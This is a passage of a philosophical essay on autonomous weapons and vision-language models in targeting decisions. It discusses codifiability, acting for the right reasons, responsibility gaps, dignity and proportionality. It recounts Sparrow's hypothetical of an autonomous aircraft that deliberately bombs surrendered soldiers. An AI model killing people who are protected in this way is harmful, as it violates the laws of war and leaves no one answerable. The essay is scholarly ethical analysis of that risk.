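Philosophical Disquisitions sets out one objection based on codifiability. A machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could reduce it to a list of rules, and nobody can, so no machine can exercise it. The claim that nobody can do this draws on John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. McDowell argued that any code of conduct, however subtle, will eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Dancy thinks moral judgment responds to the particular case and doesn't work from general principles.

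The argument fits the robots Arkin had in mind. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would hold the laws of war in a form a machine could apply. A VLM, by contrast, learned to use the word "surrender" from a huge number of examples, without being given a definition. Philosophical Disquisitions made this reply in 2015, when it suggested that machine learning might remove the need for an explicit code. The first premise now looks false, or at least unproven. A trained network does follow a fixed procedure, but it is nothing like the list of principles whose existence McDowell denied.

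Learning from examples gets around the philosophical obstacle, but a practical worry remains because no one can check the rules in advance. Lawyers could read a written code before a war and object to particular rules, but a learned model has nothing comparable for them to read. The evidence that it judges well therefore consists mostly of test results, with all the limits on testing described above.

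Sparrow raises a related difficulty for systems that consult a human in morally hard cases. He argues that recognising such a case takes as much moral understanding as resolving it, so a machine that can't be trusted to resolve one can't be trusted to ask for help either. This seems too strong, since a junior doctor can often tell that a patient needs a specialist without knowing what is wrong. People can test whether a VLM can do the same by giving it hard cases and counting how many it refers to a human.

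### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues also object that a machine can't act for moral reasons, even when it does exactly what morality requires. They imagine a racist soldier who joins a just war in order to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He attacks only lawful targets, yet something is wrong with his conduct, and with an army that would choose to send him. They think an autonomous weapon resembles a second imagined soldier, a sociopath who feels nothing about killing.

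This argument still applies to models that learn from examples. More data might make a model's answers match those of good people, but giving the same answers isn't the same as caring about the same things. A VLM can write "he has surrendered, so we must not shoot", and even if that sentence were an accurate account of what produced the output, Purves and colleagues would say that the model has no attitude towards the man's life. Someone who thinks a machine could have such attitudes will disagree, and that dispute is about the nature of minds.

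The best reply to the objection that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons is that they cannot act for the wrong ones either, while real armies contain people who act from hatred, fear or boredom. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, human troops are preferable only if we imagine them as ideal. James Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) also rejects the argument of Purves and colleagues as unsound.

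Another reply is that we should examine the reasons of the people who send the weapon. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that such machines "inherit their goals from us" and can malfunction but can't commit war crimes. This reply works well for a missile that targets radars, but less well when a VLM has interpreted an ambiguous scene, because the commander may have had no view about why one man was a threat and the man beside him was not.

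Purves and colleagues don't think their objection is decisive. They say a weapon that was morally much better than soldiers in other ways could outweigh it. The objection also has little force when a VLM only supplies evidence, because the officer who acts on it can have their own reasons. It has no force when the model's output leads to holding fire, because a person has no grounds for complaint if a machine spares him without grasping the value of his life.

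### Who answers for a mistake?

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A person who did this would be tried for war crimes. He thinks that just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and he considers who that could be in this case.

The programmers are hard to blame, because they may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets, and a system that learns will do things they could neither predict nor control. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as with artillery, but the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. The machine itself can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow extends the problem to cases where a human makes the final decision, such as a fighter pilot who relies on a computer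 that interprets radar data and marks each aircraft as friend or foe. An officer relying on a VLM is in a similar position.

Simpson and Müller reply with a comparison to child soldiers. Children may be too immature to bear full responsibility for killing, but the adults who armed them are still responsible. In the same way, people who give a lethal task to a machine that isn't competent to perform it are answerable for the results. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, likewise argues that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons.

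Simpson and Müller apply the engineering idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system must be, to machines that are competent but imperfect. A regulator sets the level, engineers build to it, and commanders stay within the conditions it assumes. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that follow. If everyone does their part, there may still be deaths for which nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when an exceptional flood destroys a well-built bridge. They say that using a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants could, in principle, be permissible.

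This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that responsibility must disappear, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that sometimes causes hallucinations. One patient's hallucination doesn't show whether the drug is within its tolerance level, so someone has to count the cases across many patients. To tell whether a wrong strike was a permissible malfunction or a culpable one, investigators would likewise need to know how often the model had erred elsewhere, but armies seem not to publish even whether software nominated a particular target. Without such records, nobody can assign the responsibility that exists in theory.

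### Dignity

A person might accept that someone is responsible for a killing and still think it degrading to be killed on a machine's assessment. Sparrow develops this argument from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, with an attitude directed at him and not just at the situation. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, it can seem that nobody has taken any attitude towards the person it targets.

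Sparrow himself sees a problem with this. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know who is there either. If the missile is a tool through which the officer kills, an autonomous weapon might be one too. He therefore bases his final argument on what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse doesn't hurt the dead, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on convention. He thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin.

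A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins similarly observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon should be morally much worse than being killed by a human combatant. If a bombardment aimed at no one in particular is compatible with respect, it is hard to see why a weapon that at least examines its target is not.

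The reply answers the claim that such killing is inherently disrespectful. It is weaker against Sparrow's argument from convention, because people may reasonably draw a line between weapons that are otherwise alike. But conventions change, and if people got used to these weapons and felt less revulsion, his objection would weaken too.

Another consideration is what the people at risk would want. Sparrow discusses the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was so much more destructive. He answers that someone choosing between two ways of being put in danger hasn't freely consented to either. He is right, so their preference can't justify the attack. But if the attack is going to happen anyway, it seems odd to protect their dignity by choosing the method they fear more.

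When a VLM only advises an officer, the dignity argument is strong mainly if the officer approves the strike without considering the target's life.

### Is proportionality a measurement?

A different objection is that some targeting questions, most clearly proportionality, have no correct answer for a machine to find. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too much on computational models risks displacing the contextual, qualitative judgment that proportionality requires, and could make civilian harm seem normal.

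From 2011 the American military used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed a more senior officer's approval. The values were meant to determine who approved a strike, not whether it was lawful. But an officer who knows the limit is ten may easily come to think of eight deaths as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

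The best reply is that the present law leaves too much to the individual commander. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, points out that many targeting rules are vague and give commanders wide discretion. Software needs precise parameters, so he expects AI to make the rules more objective, including the one on proportionality. This could be an improvement, because two commanders who face the same facts might reach the same decision. A court or a parliament could also examine the parameters, which it can't do with a commander's instincts.

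But someone would still have to choose those parameters. If the software treats a bridge as worth five civilian lives, someone already made that judgment, perhaps without this bridge in mind. Training a model on commanders' past decisions wouldn't avoid the choice either, because the model would also learn from commanders who were too willing to accept civilian deaths.

A model's estimate of expected harm is a forecast, so an army can check it against what happened. If a model predicts an average of four civilian deaths per strike and investigators later find an average of eight, it is underestimating harm and someone should correct it. A model with a good record could deserve considerable weight as evidence of expected harm. But no number of trials can show that a machine is right about whether eight deaths would be excessive, because that judgment is not a forecast.
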